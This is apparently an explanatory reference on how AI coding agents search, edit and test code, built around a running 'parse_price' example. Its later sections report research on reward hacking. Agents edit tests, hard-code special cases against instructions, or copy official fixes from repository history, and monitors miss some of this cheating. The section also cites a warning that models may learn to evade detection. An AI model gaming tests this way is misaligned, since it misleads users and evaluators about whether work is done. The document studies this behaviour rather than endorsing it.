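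Real models do not have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The larger models were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best one in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first.

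The history was part of the cause. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into it, the models made more new mistakes, and using a larger model did not solve this. Models that reason before they answer were not affected in the same way. Keeping a total is much simpler than programming, and the task offered no tests that could reveal a mistake, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a coding agent can work. But they suggest that old errors in the history can cause new ones.

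Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-agent's edits. An attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Some of the drop may arise because edits that fail once tend to be harder.

### Recovering from mistakes

The 60% figure assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline. If an agent corrected four out of five mistakes, the effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.8%, and a 50-step run would succeed about 90% of the time.

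Coding agents can make mistakes and still succeed. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of trouble, such as error messages, appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs. The agent responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of the successful runs, but it did so while success was still possible in only 37% of the failed runs. Most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible.

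The 71% figure covers only successful runs, so it doesn't measure the chance of recovering from a mistake. That chance may be fairly low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a decision as such a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. Reading an irrelevant file would not count, but replacing only the first comma in `parse_price` might. The agent would recover from that mistake if it later tested a price above a million and corrected the line.

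Recovery takes extra steps, so the length of a run is a poor guide to how well it is going. Yang and colleagues reported that SWE-agent tended to "succeed quickly and fail slowly", with a median of 12 steps for successful runs and a mean of 21 for unsuccessful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that task difficulty may explain much of this pattern, since hard tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. On 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps on average, 44.0 compared with 39.6.

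### Summarizing the history

A long run can also fill the context window. Reading one large file or running a command with a lot of output may use thousands of tokens. SWE-agent shortened all but the last five results to a single line each. It solved more tasks this way than with the full history, as the table above shows.

Current harnesses instead summarize the conversation, a process their developers call compaction. When the history nears the limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary that keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code. Codex at first did this only when the user typed a command, but later did it automatically.

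A summary can leave out something that matters later. If the shop's programmer begins by asking the agent not to change the checkout page, that instruction may be missing from the summary 100 steps later. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can disappear this way.

Cursor trained Composer 2 to write better summaries. The score at the end of a run also applied to the summaries written along the way, so training discouraged summaries that lost important information. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking a model for a summary with a separate prompt.

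### Project instruction files

Programmers can put lasting instructions in a file in the repository. Claude Code uses a file named `CLAUDE.md`, and Codex uses `AGENTS.md`, which Claude Code can also read. The shop's file might contain these lines:

```
Run the tests with `npm test`.
Prices arrive as text and may contain commas.
Do not edit files in the `generated` folder.
```

Anthropic recommends this file for permanent rules because Claude Code includes it in every request, even after summarizing the conversation. In Codex, a file in a subfolder takes priority over one higher up, and a direct request from the user takes priority over both. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) advises programmers to use these files to tell Codex how to navigate the project and which tests to run, although the company also reported good results without them.

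An instruction file is only more text to the model, which may fail to follow it. If a rule must never be broken, the harness has to enforce it, for example by blocking the tool that could break it.

### From AutoGPT to the agents of late 2026

AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, put GPT-4 in a loop and let it pursue almost any goal a user typed in. It attracted a lot of attention but often got stuck. Aider, also from 2023, was more limited and more practical. It gave the model a map of the repository and applied the model's changes to the files.

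In March 2024 the company Cognition announced Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer. Devin could plan a task, edit files, use a terminal and search the web. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) dates the wave of software agents from this announcement and lists SWE-agent and Agentless among those that followed. Cursor added an agent to its editor late in 2024.

The large AI companies followed in 2025, first with Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex. In May, OpenAI added a version of Codex that ran on the company's servers. Each task had its own copy of the repository and usually took 1 to 30 minutes, and a user could start several at once. Google's Jules and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which also became widely available for testing that month, similarly worked in the background.

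The first cloud version of Codex did not let users correct it while it worked. By late 2026, Claude Code users could type a correction during a run, and the model would receive it after the current tool calls. Claude Code also ran the same loop in code editors, in a desktop app, on the web and in Slack. Cursor had begun to train its own models and had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI.

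Lynch argued in October 2026 that the models had improved enormously while the harnesses had "just stayed bad". When Lynch asked OpenCode for a new feature in a small web app, it divided the work into 10 parts and did them one after another, although many could have run at the same time. Claude Code often waited several minutes for tests to finish before starting to write the description of a change. Another agent, left to work overnight, stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch.

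These are one developer's experiences, and the harness may not have caused all of them. In the overnight case, the model produced a question instead of a tool call, and the loop ended as designed. Better training could prevent this, but so could a harness that prompted the model to pick a name and continue. Liu and Han's finding that the harness has little effect on scores does not contradict Lynch. They counted solved tasks, and an agent that stops overnight can still solve its task the next morning.

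## Finding and editing files

A coding agent has to find the relevant code before changing it. In a small project, the harness may be able to give the model every file, as Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* notes. In a larger one, the model has to request searches and choose which files to read.

### Searching for text

The oldest search tool still in common use is grep, a program from 1973 that prints every line matching a pattern. *Fast regex search*, an article by Marti from Cursor, reports that most harnesses use a faster successor called ripgrep. The pattern can be ordinary text or a regular expression, a notation for describing kinds of text. In the online shop, the pattern `parse_price\(` matches the function's name followed by an opening parenthesis, so it finds calls to the function and skips most comments that only mention it. The code editor Zed recommends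 this kind of search before renaming a function.

Search results take up space in the context window, so harnesses limit them. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's text search returns only the names of matching files by default, though it can also return the matching lines. It skips files the project excludes from version control, such as generated code. A second tool finds files by name and returns up to 100 matches. For example, the pattern `**/*.js` finds the project's JavaScript files.

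A search that wrongly returns nothing can mislead the model. Earlier versions of Claude Code reported "No files found" when the search pattern was invalid, even if matching text existed. A model looking for calls to `parse_price` might then have concluded that there were none. Claude Code now returns the error so the model can correct the pattern.

Some agents can also use a language server, a program that analyzes code by the rules of its programming language. The server can find where a function is defined and used without confusing it with another function of the same name. Copilot has a tool for this in Visual Studio Code, while Claude Code users have to install a plugin for their language first.

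### Searching by meaning

Text search works only if the model can guess a word that appears in the code. Semantic search looks for code with a meaning similar to the query's. In an example from Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, the question "where do we handle authentication?" finds `middleware/session.ts`, a file that doesn't contain the word "authentication".

This requires an index, which the harness or an online service prepares in advance. Cursor divided the code into chunks, such as functions, and used an embedding model to convert each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent searched, the same model converted the question into a vector, and the system returned the chunks with the closest vectors. Cursor updated the index every five minutes for files that had changed.

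*Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between searching an index and searching on demand, based on work at Cognition, the company behind Devin. Searching an index is fast, but it does poorly on questions that require following a chain of calls through several files, and irrelevant results can distract the model. Searching on demand can follow the chain but takes many steps. Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for code.

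Cognition's solution was to train a small, fast model that does nothing but search. It makes up to eight searches or file reads at once, takes at most four turns, and returns a list of files and line numbers to the main agent. The training score combined precision (*P*), the share of the returned code that was relevant, with recall (*R*), the share of the relevant code that the model returned:

F = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

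This formula favors precision. A search with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.55. Pan and colleagues chose it because irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code, which the agent could usually find with a few more searches. On a sample of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, an agent with this helper solved as many tasks as it did without it, in much less time.

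### Which products use an index

Cursor used to strongly advocate semantic search. Heule, Jia and Jain reported in *Improving agent with semantic search* that adding it to text search made Cursor's agent 12.5% more accurate on questions about code. The effect on users' work was much smaller, partly because many requests need no search. The amount of agent-written code that users kept rose by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files.

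In July 2026, Cursor removed semantic search from its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' change log *Cursor Docs* (2026). In Alphayellowcat's forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, a member of Cursor's staff explained that models had become so good at text search that the semantic index no longer helped meaningfully. Another user objected that text search needs a word to start from, which is hard to guess in a project with inconsistent names. Cursor's staff replied that the agent now tries several likely words at once.

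The staff gave no figures, but a competitor's result is consistent with their explanation. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that semantic search cut the time per task by 2% and did not change the quality of the work. The benefit has probably shrunk as models have improved, although it may still be larger in big projects with poorly named code.

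An index can also speed up ordinary text search. Ripgrep has to read every file it searches, and Marti reports that this often takes more than 15 seconds in very large repositories. The classic index records which files contain each sequence of three characters. The name `parse_price` contains nine such sequences, from `par` to `ice`, so a search for it needs to read only the files that contain all nine. Cursor uses a refined version with sequences of varying length. It keeps the index on the user's computer, where it takes up about half as much space as the code.

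The leading products therefore search code differently. Cursor's *Search* now lists only its indexed text search and a subagent that explores the code. Claude Code searches on demand with ripgrep, and OpenAI directs GPT-5.3-Codex to use ripgrep and tools for listing and reading files. Copilot combines text search with a semantic index, which GitHub builds automatically for repositories on its site. If the index is missing, Copilot uses its other tools.

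### Five ways to write an edit

The model has to describe each change in a form that the harness can apply.

In the simplest form of editing, the model writes out a complete new version of the file, and the harness replaces the old one. The edit can't fail because of a text mismatch, since the harness doesn't have to find a passage in the old file. But the model may leave code out. For example, it may write a comment such as `// rest of the code unchanged` instead of copying a long function, and the harness then saves the comment in place of the function. The model may also change a line by accident while copying it.

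With search-and-replace, the model quotes the old text and gives the new text. Here is the repair of `parse_price` in the format that Aider's *Edit formats* describes, assuming that the function is in a file called `prices.js`:

```
prices.js
<<<<<<< SEARCH
  return parseFloat(text);
=======
  return parseFloat(text.replaceAll(",", ""));
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Claude Code's editing tool works the same way but receives the two pieces of text as inputs to a tool call. The old text must match the file exactly and appear only once. One wrong space makes the edit fail. If `prices.js` also has a `parse_weight` function that contains the same line, the harness can't determine which one to change. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* recommends returning an error that gives the number of matches and asks for more context. The model can then include the line `function parse_price(text) {` in the old text.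 Claude Code also lets the model replace every match at once, but here that would also change how the shop reads weights.

The file may also have changed since the model read it, perhaps because the programmer edited it. Claude Code can still apply the model's edit if the old text matches the current file exactly and in only one place. Otherwise the model has to read the file again.

A unified diff uses the same plus and minus signs as the diff near the start of this reference. It also includes a few unchanged lines around the change and a header such as `@@ -212,3 +212,3 @@`, which means the change covers three lines starting at line 212 in both versions. This header is often difficult for models because they have to state the line counts before writing the lines. If the numbers are wrong, a program that relies on them may reject the edit or put it in the wrong place. Aider's version of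 the format leaves the numbers out.

OpenAI designed its own patch format, V4A, for a tool called `apply_patch`. The format has no line numbers, and a line beginning with `@@` can name the function that contains the change:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: prices.js
@@ function parse_price(text) {
-  return parseFloat(text);
+  return parseFloat(text.replaceAll(",", ""));
*** End Patch
```

The tool can also create and delete files. An edit fails if the file doesn't exist or the quoted lines don't match its contents. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* advises developers to return a clear error message so the model can try again. Daniel Vaughan's *The V4A Diff Format* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained its models to write this format. Developers who build their own harness around these models therefore have a good reason to support the format.

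The fifth method uses two models. The main model writes a sketch that contains the changed lines and placeholders such as `// ... existing code ...`. A smaller, faster model then uses the sketch and the original file to write the complete new file. Cursor developed one of these "fast apply" models in 2024, and companies such as Morph sell them. The sketch doesn't have to match the file exactly, but the second model can put a change in the wrong place or lose code while copying. The harness may not detect these errors because the output is still a valid file.

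### What each format costs

At ten tokens per line, rewriting the shop's 400-line file takes about 4,000 output tokens. Replacing five lines takes about 100 tokens, 50 for the old lines and 50 for the new ones, plus a little for the file name and markers. A patch with three unchanged lines on each side of the change would add another 60. With a merge model, the main model writes only the short sketch, but the second model still writes all 4,000 tokens.

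The rewritten file also stays in the conversation history. If the run continues for 20 more steps, the harness sends those 4,000 tokens 20 more times, adding 80,000 input tokens, although reusing earlier computation reduces the cost. Failed edits narrow the gap only slightly, because even a five-line replacement that took three attempts would use about 300 output tokens. The extra steps would cost more than the edits themselves and make the user wait.

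Whole-file rewriting is still better in some cases. A new file has no old text to quote. For a large change, search-and-replace has to include the old and new versions of each line, which takes about 20 tokens per replaced line, while a rewrite takes 10 tokens for every line in the file. The two use the same number of tokens when the change replaces half the file, which is 200 lines in this example. In a very short file, the difference is too small to matter. Rewriting also suits weaker models that can't produce the other formats reliably. Aider's *Editing format* calls it the easiest format for a model, and Aider uses it by default with lesser-known models.

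### Measuring the formats

The best format depends on the model. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes an early test of how often a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo left out code. The model's score rose from 20% with search-and-replace to 61% with Aider's simplified unified diff, and the number of tasks in which it wrote a comment instead of the code fell from 12 to 4. Telling the model that the user was blind or would tip it $2,000, as some users had suggested, lowered the score with both formats.

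*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested edit formats separately from programming ability. The researchers collected 1,000 real single-file edits in five programming languages. They gave the model the old and new code, so it only had to write the edit that turned the old code into the new. They applied the edit and checked whether the result matched the new code exactly, ignoring blank lines. The table gives the share of correct edits for seven of the models.

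| Correct edits (Glukhov and colleagues) | Search-and-replace | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 78% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 68% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7% | 50% | 44% |

Search-and-replace worked better for every model in the table except the small GPT-4.1-nano. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at choosing distinctive text to quote and that an error in one replacement doesn't spoil the others.

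Leaving out the line numbers lowered the scores of five of the seven models, even though the test ignored the numbers whenever it could place the edit without them. Writing the numbers may help a model keep its changes in the right order. The models had probably also seen far more diffs with line numbers than without them during training.

Training clearly affected which edit format GPT-4.1 used. When the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, the model wrote V4A instead in more than half of cases, and only 34% of its edits were correct. When the prompt described the format, 76% were correct.

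Aider and Diff-XYZ measured different things, so their results do not conflict. Aider's test required the model to work out the change, and the format could affect whether it wrote all of the code, while Diff-XYZ gave the model the finished code. Diff-XYZ also allowed only one attempt and used models that did not reason before answering, whereas an agent receives an error message and can try again. The Diff-XYZ scores therefore probably exaggerate how much the format matters in practice, especially with the stronger models of late 2026.

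The shell-only mini-SWE-agent did well in Liu and Han's comparison, which supports this view, although the harnesses differed in more than their editing tools.

Diff-XYZ also offers some evidence about merge models. In another of its tasks, the model had to write the new file from the old file and an edit. With search-and-replace edits, Claude 4 Sonnet got 97% exactly right, GPT-4.1-mini 94% and GPT-4.1-nano 54%. A fairly small model can therefore merge precise edits well. A sketch with placeholders is less precise and probably harder to merge, although a model trained for merging might do better than these general ones.

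### Changes across several files

If the programmer asks the agent to give `parse_price` a second input for the currency, the agent also has to update the two files that call it. If the agent misses one, the shop may show the wrong price on that page, because JavaScript doesn't report an error when a call leaves out an input.

A text search for `parse_price\(` finds ordinary calls but misses `prices.map(parse_price)`, where no opening parenthesis follows the function's name. Searching for the name alone finds both, along with every comment that mentions it. A language server can usually find both uses. In languages that check types, Claude Code's language server plugins also report type errors after each edit, which can reveal a call that no longer fits the function. Visual Studio Code's documentation warns that Copilot's searches may still miss relevant files and advises users to name the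 important ones in their request.

Changes to several files can also fail halfway. OpenAI's example for `apply_patch` renames a function from `fib` to `fibonacci`, and a second file imports that function by name. If the rename succeeds but the edit to the second file fails, the program stops working. OpenAI lets developers decide whether the harness should keep the successful edits or reverse them when another edit fails. Keeping them is reasonable if the model receives the error and can repair the second file, but the project remains broken until it does.

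An agent may also change more than the programmer asked for. While repairing `parse_price`, it might rename variables or reformat the rest of the file, and the two-line diff could grow to hundreds of lines. An agent that rewrites whole files can do this with every edit. A search-and-replace edit changes only the quoted text, though the model can still request more edits. OpenAI recommends telling the model to make small, focused changes.

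### Undoing edits

Most projects record their changes with Git, a program that can also undo an agent's edits. The command `git restore prices.js` normally returns the file to its last committed version. It also discards the programmer's own uncommitted changes to the file, so it is safer to commit those before the agent starts. Aider commits each of its changes automatically, which lets the programmer reverse one without losing the others. When several agents work at once, each can have its own copy of the files.

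Anthropic's text editor tool originally had a command that let the model undo its last edit. The company removed it from the version it released in April 2025 for Claude 4, and now advises developers to copy important files before the model edits them. The model can still reverse a replacement by repeating it with the old and new text swapped, if the new text appears only once in the file.

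## Running tests and acting on the results

After editing a file, an agent can run the code to check whether the change worked. This requires a working copy of the project. The online shop, for example, may need a particular version of the program that runs its JavaScript, a dozen third-party libraries and a test database. A container packages these with the code so the project runs the same way on any computer.

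A container can also serve as a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. If the agent runs a command that deletes every file, only the files in the container disappear, and the harness can start a new container. But if the container holds the password for the real customer database and can connect to it, the agent can still delete the customers' records.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run* that a company has to set up and maintain a tested container for every repository and release. In their experiments, environment problems such as a missing library spoiled 15% to 34% of the test runs that Claude Code and Codex made after their first edit.

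### The test cycle on `parse_price`

Once the project runs, a careful agent reproduces the bug before changing anything. It writes a test that should pass after the repair and runs it on the faulty code:

```js
test("reads a price with a comma", () => {
  expect(parse_price("1,299.00")).toBe(1299);
});
```

The test fails, and the output lists the expected value, 1299, and the actual value, 1. Suppose the agent then changes the faulty line to `return parseInt(text.replaceAll(",", ""));`. The built-in function `parseInt` reads only whole numbers, but 1299.00 is a whole number, so the new test passes.

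The agent then runs the shop's full test suite, and an old test fails because "45.50" now gives 45 instead of 45.5. The model can work out from the failure message that the new line drops the cents. It replaces `parseInt` with `parseFloat`, runs everything again, and both tests pass.

| Test | Original code | With `parseInt` | With `parseFloat` and no commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,299.00" gives 1299 | fails | passes | passes |
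| "45.50" gives 45.5 | passes | fails | passes |

Researchers call the test in the top row a fail-to-pass test, because it fails before the repair and must pass afterward. The one below it is a pass-to-pass test, which passes before the repair and must keep passing. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench grades every repair with hidden tests of both types. Both are needed because an agent that changes nothing passes every pass-to-pass test, and the `parseInt` version passes the fail-to-pass test while undercharging for most of the shop's goods.

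Agents differ in how often they go through this cycle. In 7,745 public recordings of SWE-bench runs, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent averaged 2, and Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands almost 19. Some tests that agents write are temporary and check very little. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents use them to inspect a program's behavior by printing values as it runs.

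### How much error messages help

People program by running code, reading the error and trying again, so researchers expected models to benefit from doing the same. Early results were disappointing. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and two weaker models short Python problems with a complete set of tests. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repair.

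Repairs use computation, so the researchers compared them with an equal number of fresh attempts. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote 2 programs and tried 10 repairs of each, the rate was 3% lower than with 22 fresh ones. Starting from a variety of programs helped more than repeatedly repairing a bad one.

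An error message shows that a program is wrong, but the model still has to work out why, and this was the main obstacle to repair. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by human programmers. When GPT-4 received the human explanations, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

A current agent can investigate an error better because it can open another file or print a value before trying a repair. The code its model writes also needs fewer repairs. Lin and colleagues gave 200 SWE-bench tasks each to Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex, with GPT-5.2. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the researchers told them not to run tests and left out the libraries that the projects needed.

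| Tasks solved out of 100 (Lin and colleagues) | Without running code | With running code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |

Success rates with and without running code differed by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In 21 cases an agent succeeded only when it could run code, and in 16 cases only when it couldn't. The agents finished more than half of the tasks with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. Without running code, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long, while Codex saved much less.

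Tests may still help an agent despite this result, because with 100 tasks per comparison, a real benefit of several points could go undetected. When the researchers blocked Claude Code's test commands instead of relying on instructions, the difference on Verified grew from three points to four. The tasks are also well-known bugs in public Python projects, and the models may have seen some of the repairs during training. To address this, Lin and colleagues tested an older open model whose training data ends before SWE-bench Verified came out, and it solved 10% of the tasks in both conditions. But Verified is a selection from SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, so that model could have seen the repairs too.

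Training on test results has improved first attempts as well as repairs. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to fix bugs and to revise its work when a test failed. Its success rate before any feedback rose from 61.2% to 68.3%. Feedback from a separate test-writing model then added 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.9 points before the training.

Repair still does badly when the model has misunderstood the task. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites a finding that, for this reason, several rounds of repair can do worse than fresh attempts on competitive programming problems. But a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), calls the results of repair from feedback strong. Its examples include database tuning, where running the system shows what is slowing it down. Error messages probably help most when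 they contain information the model couldn't have worked out by reading the code.

### Why a passing test is weak evidence

This version of `parse_price` passes both tests in the table above:

```js
function parse_price(text) {
  if (text === "1,299.00") return 1299;
  return parseFloat(text);
}
```

A fix hard-coded for the tested price passes but leaves the bug in place for every other price with a comma, so the shop would still sell a $1,399 laptop for $1. An honest mistake, such as removing only the first comma, can also pass because the test checks just one of the many prices the function has to handle. Hidden tests can be few as well. Tao and colleagues report that the median task in SWE-bench Verified has only one fail-to-pass test.

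*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on larger programs. The researchers gave agents a written specification and tests that checked each feature separately, but hid tests that combined the features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but agents passed fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers treat this gap as a measure of how much agents game the tests, although ordinary mistakes in combining features could also cause it.

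Tests that an agent writes itself can also miss errors in its repair. Tao and colleagues describe a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the function for other lists and then test it only on those. The test passes because the repair and the test are based on the same misunderstanding, so asking the agent for more tests may not help.

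An agent can also stop work too early because such a test passes. Lin and colleagues examined tasks that an agent failed both with and without running code. Among the failures in which the agent had tested its edits, at least one test run had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. Some of those runs may have covered only part of the problem, but the results show that a passing test is weak evidence that the edits are correct.

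Tao and colleagues had one agent write a test from the bug report while another repaired the code. The harness kept the test only if it failed on the original code, and the repairing agent could not change the test. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. It rose by only 0.7 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because those tasks require more behaviors than one test covers.

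The method made results worse when a weaker model both wrote the tests and solved the tasks. The untrained Qwen model solved 61.2% of the tasks without a test and 57.3% with its own tests. Only 22% of its tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference repair, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. With GPT-5.6's tests, the Qwen model solved 65.3% of the tasks.

*REAgent* (2026) reports that imperfect tests can still help substantially, although only 23% to 46% of its own tests were correct. Both can be true if the benefit depends on how the agent responds to a failing test. A wrong test may improve the repair if it leads the agent to recheck its work, but will make the repair worse if the agent changes correct code until the test passes.

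### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent may also exploit the tests deliberately, which researchers call reward hacking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by altering tests from SWE-bench Verified to contradict the task description. For the shop, this could mean a test that expects `parse_price("1,299.00")` to return 1300. They told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so it could pass only by breaking the instructions.

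When the researchers changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models usually wrote special cases like the one for "1,299.00". GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems, so these rates depend heavily on the setting.

Several changes lowered the rates:

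- **Clearer instructions.** On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report a flawed test. On SWE-bench tasks of the same kind, stricter wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%.
- **Less access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them avoided most of that loss, but they could still write special cases.
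- **A way to stop.** When agents could end the task by asking for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Newer models have also cheated somewhat less on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model), gives cheating rates of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Instructing the models not to cheat lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20%. Cheating is rarer when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on tasks that the models could usually solve.

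Some benchmarks make cheating much easier than others. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to check recordings of successful runs for cheating. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents most often cheated by finding the official fix in the repository's history. The table counts a task if the agent cheated in any successful attempt at it.

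| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed cheating (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 96 |

Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or the repository's history, so the table is a rough guide to differences between models. This method is also less of a risk for the shop's programmer, because their repository doesn't yet contain the repair. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%.

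GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in other evaluations too. R&D World reported that METR, an organization that tests AI models, detected so much cheating that it could not produce a capability score. In its own report on the model, METR (2026) warned that a large drop in bad behavior in later models might mean those models had learned to evade detection.

The figures suggest that Fable 5.1 actually cheats less than Fable 5. It passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. If Fable 5.1 had only hidden its cheating, it would probably have passed them too. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is less clear, because 71 cases of cheating disappeared but the number of passed tasks fell by only 8. It may have solved the rest honestly, since it is a stronger model, or some cheating may have gone undetected.

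Detection can fail. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for cheating in recordings of agents attempting their impossible SWE-bench tasks, the models found 42% to 65% of it. In one missed case, an agent had justified following the altered test as "backward compatibility".

### Would a project accept the change?

An agent can pass a project's tests without cheating and still write code that is unsuitable for the project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified in three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and most had passed the benchmark's tests.

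The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without being told who had written which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows that such decisions vary a good deal. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The agents scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged the work than when the tests did.

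Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, because they broke other code, or because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes often had problems with basic function even though they passed the tests. With Claude Opus 4, more of the remaining problems concerned only code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'.

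METR does not claim that the agents were unable to produce acceptable work. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions about a project's style might also have prevented some rejections. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

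### The value of tests to an agent working alone

A failing test is usually better evidence than a passing one, because one wrong result shows that something needs attention. METR had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have accepted a change for only one of those issues.

The tests can be wrong, however. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some hidden tests require details that the task description omits, so they reject working code. Others check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

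An agent working without a human still has no better way to check a program's behavior than running tests. If it rereads its own repair, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, whereas a test result comes from running the program. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6's success rate rose by 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro when it received feedback from the benchmarks' hidden tests. An agent doesn't normally have access to such tests, but a programmer can provide something similar by writing precise tests before the agent starts.

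Models can also learn to write better tests. Tao and colleagues gave their test-writing model no reward unless its test failed on the original code and passed on the reference repair. They then ran the test on other correct and incorrect repairs and calculated its accuracy:

accuracy = (share of correct repairs that pass + share of incorrect repairs that fail) / 2

The candidate repairs for `parse_price` might be the correct one and three wrong ones: the version with `parseInt`, the version that removes only the first comma, and the special case for "1,299.00". All four pass a test with the price "1,299.00", so the test's accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5, and it earns a reward of 0.2. Only the correct repair passes a test that expects "1,299,000.50" to give 1299000.5, so that test's accuracy is 1 and it earns the full reward of 1. After this training, the share of the Qwen model's tests that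 failed on the original code and passed on the reference repair rose from 22% to 62%. Its tests then improved the repairs, whereas before training they had made them worse.

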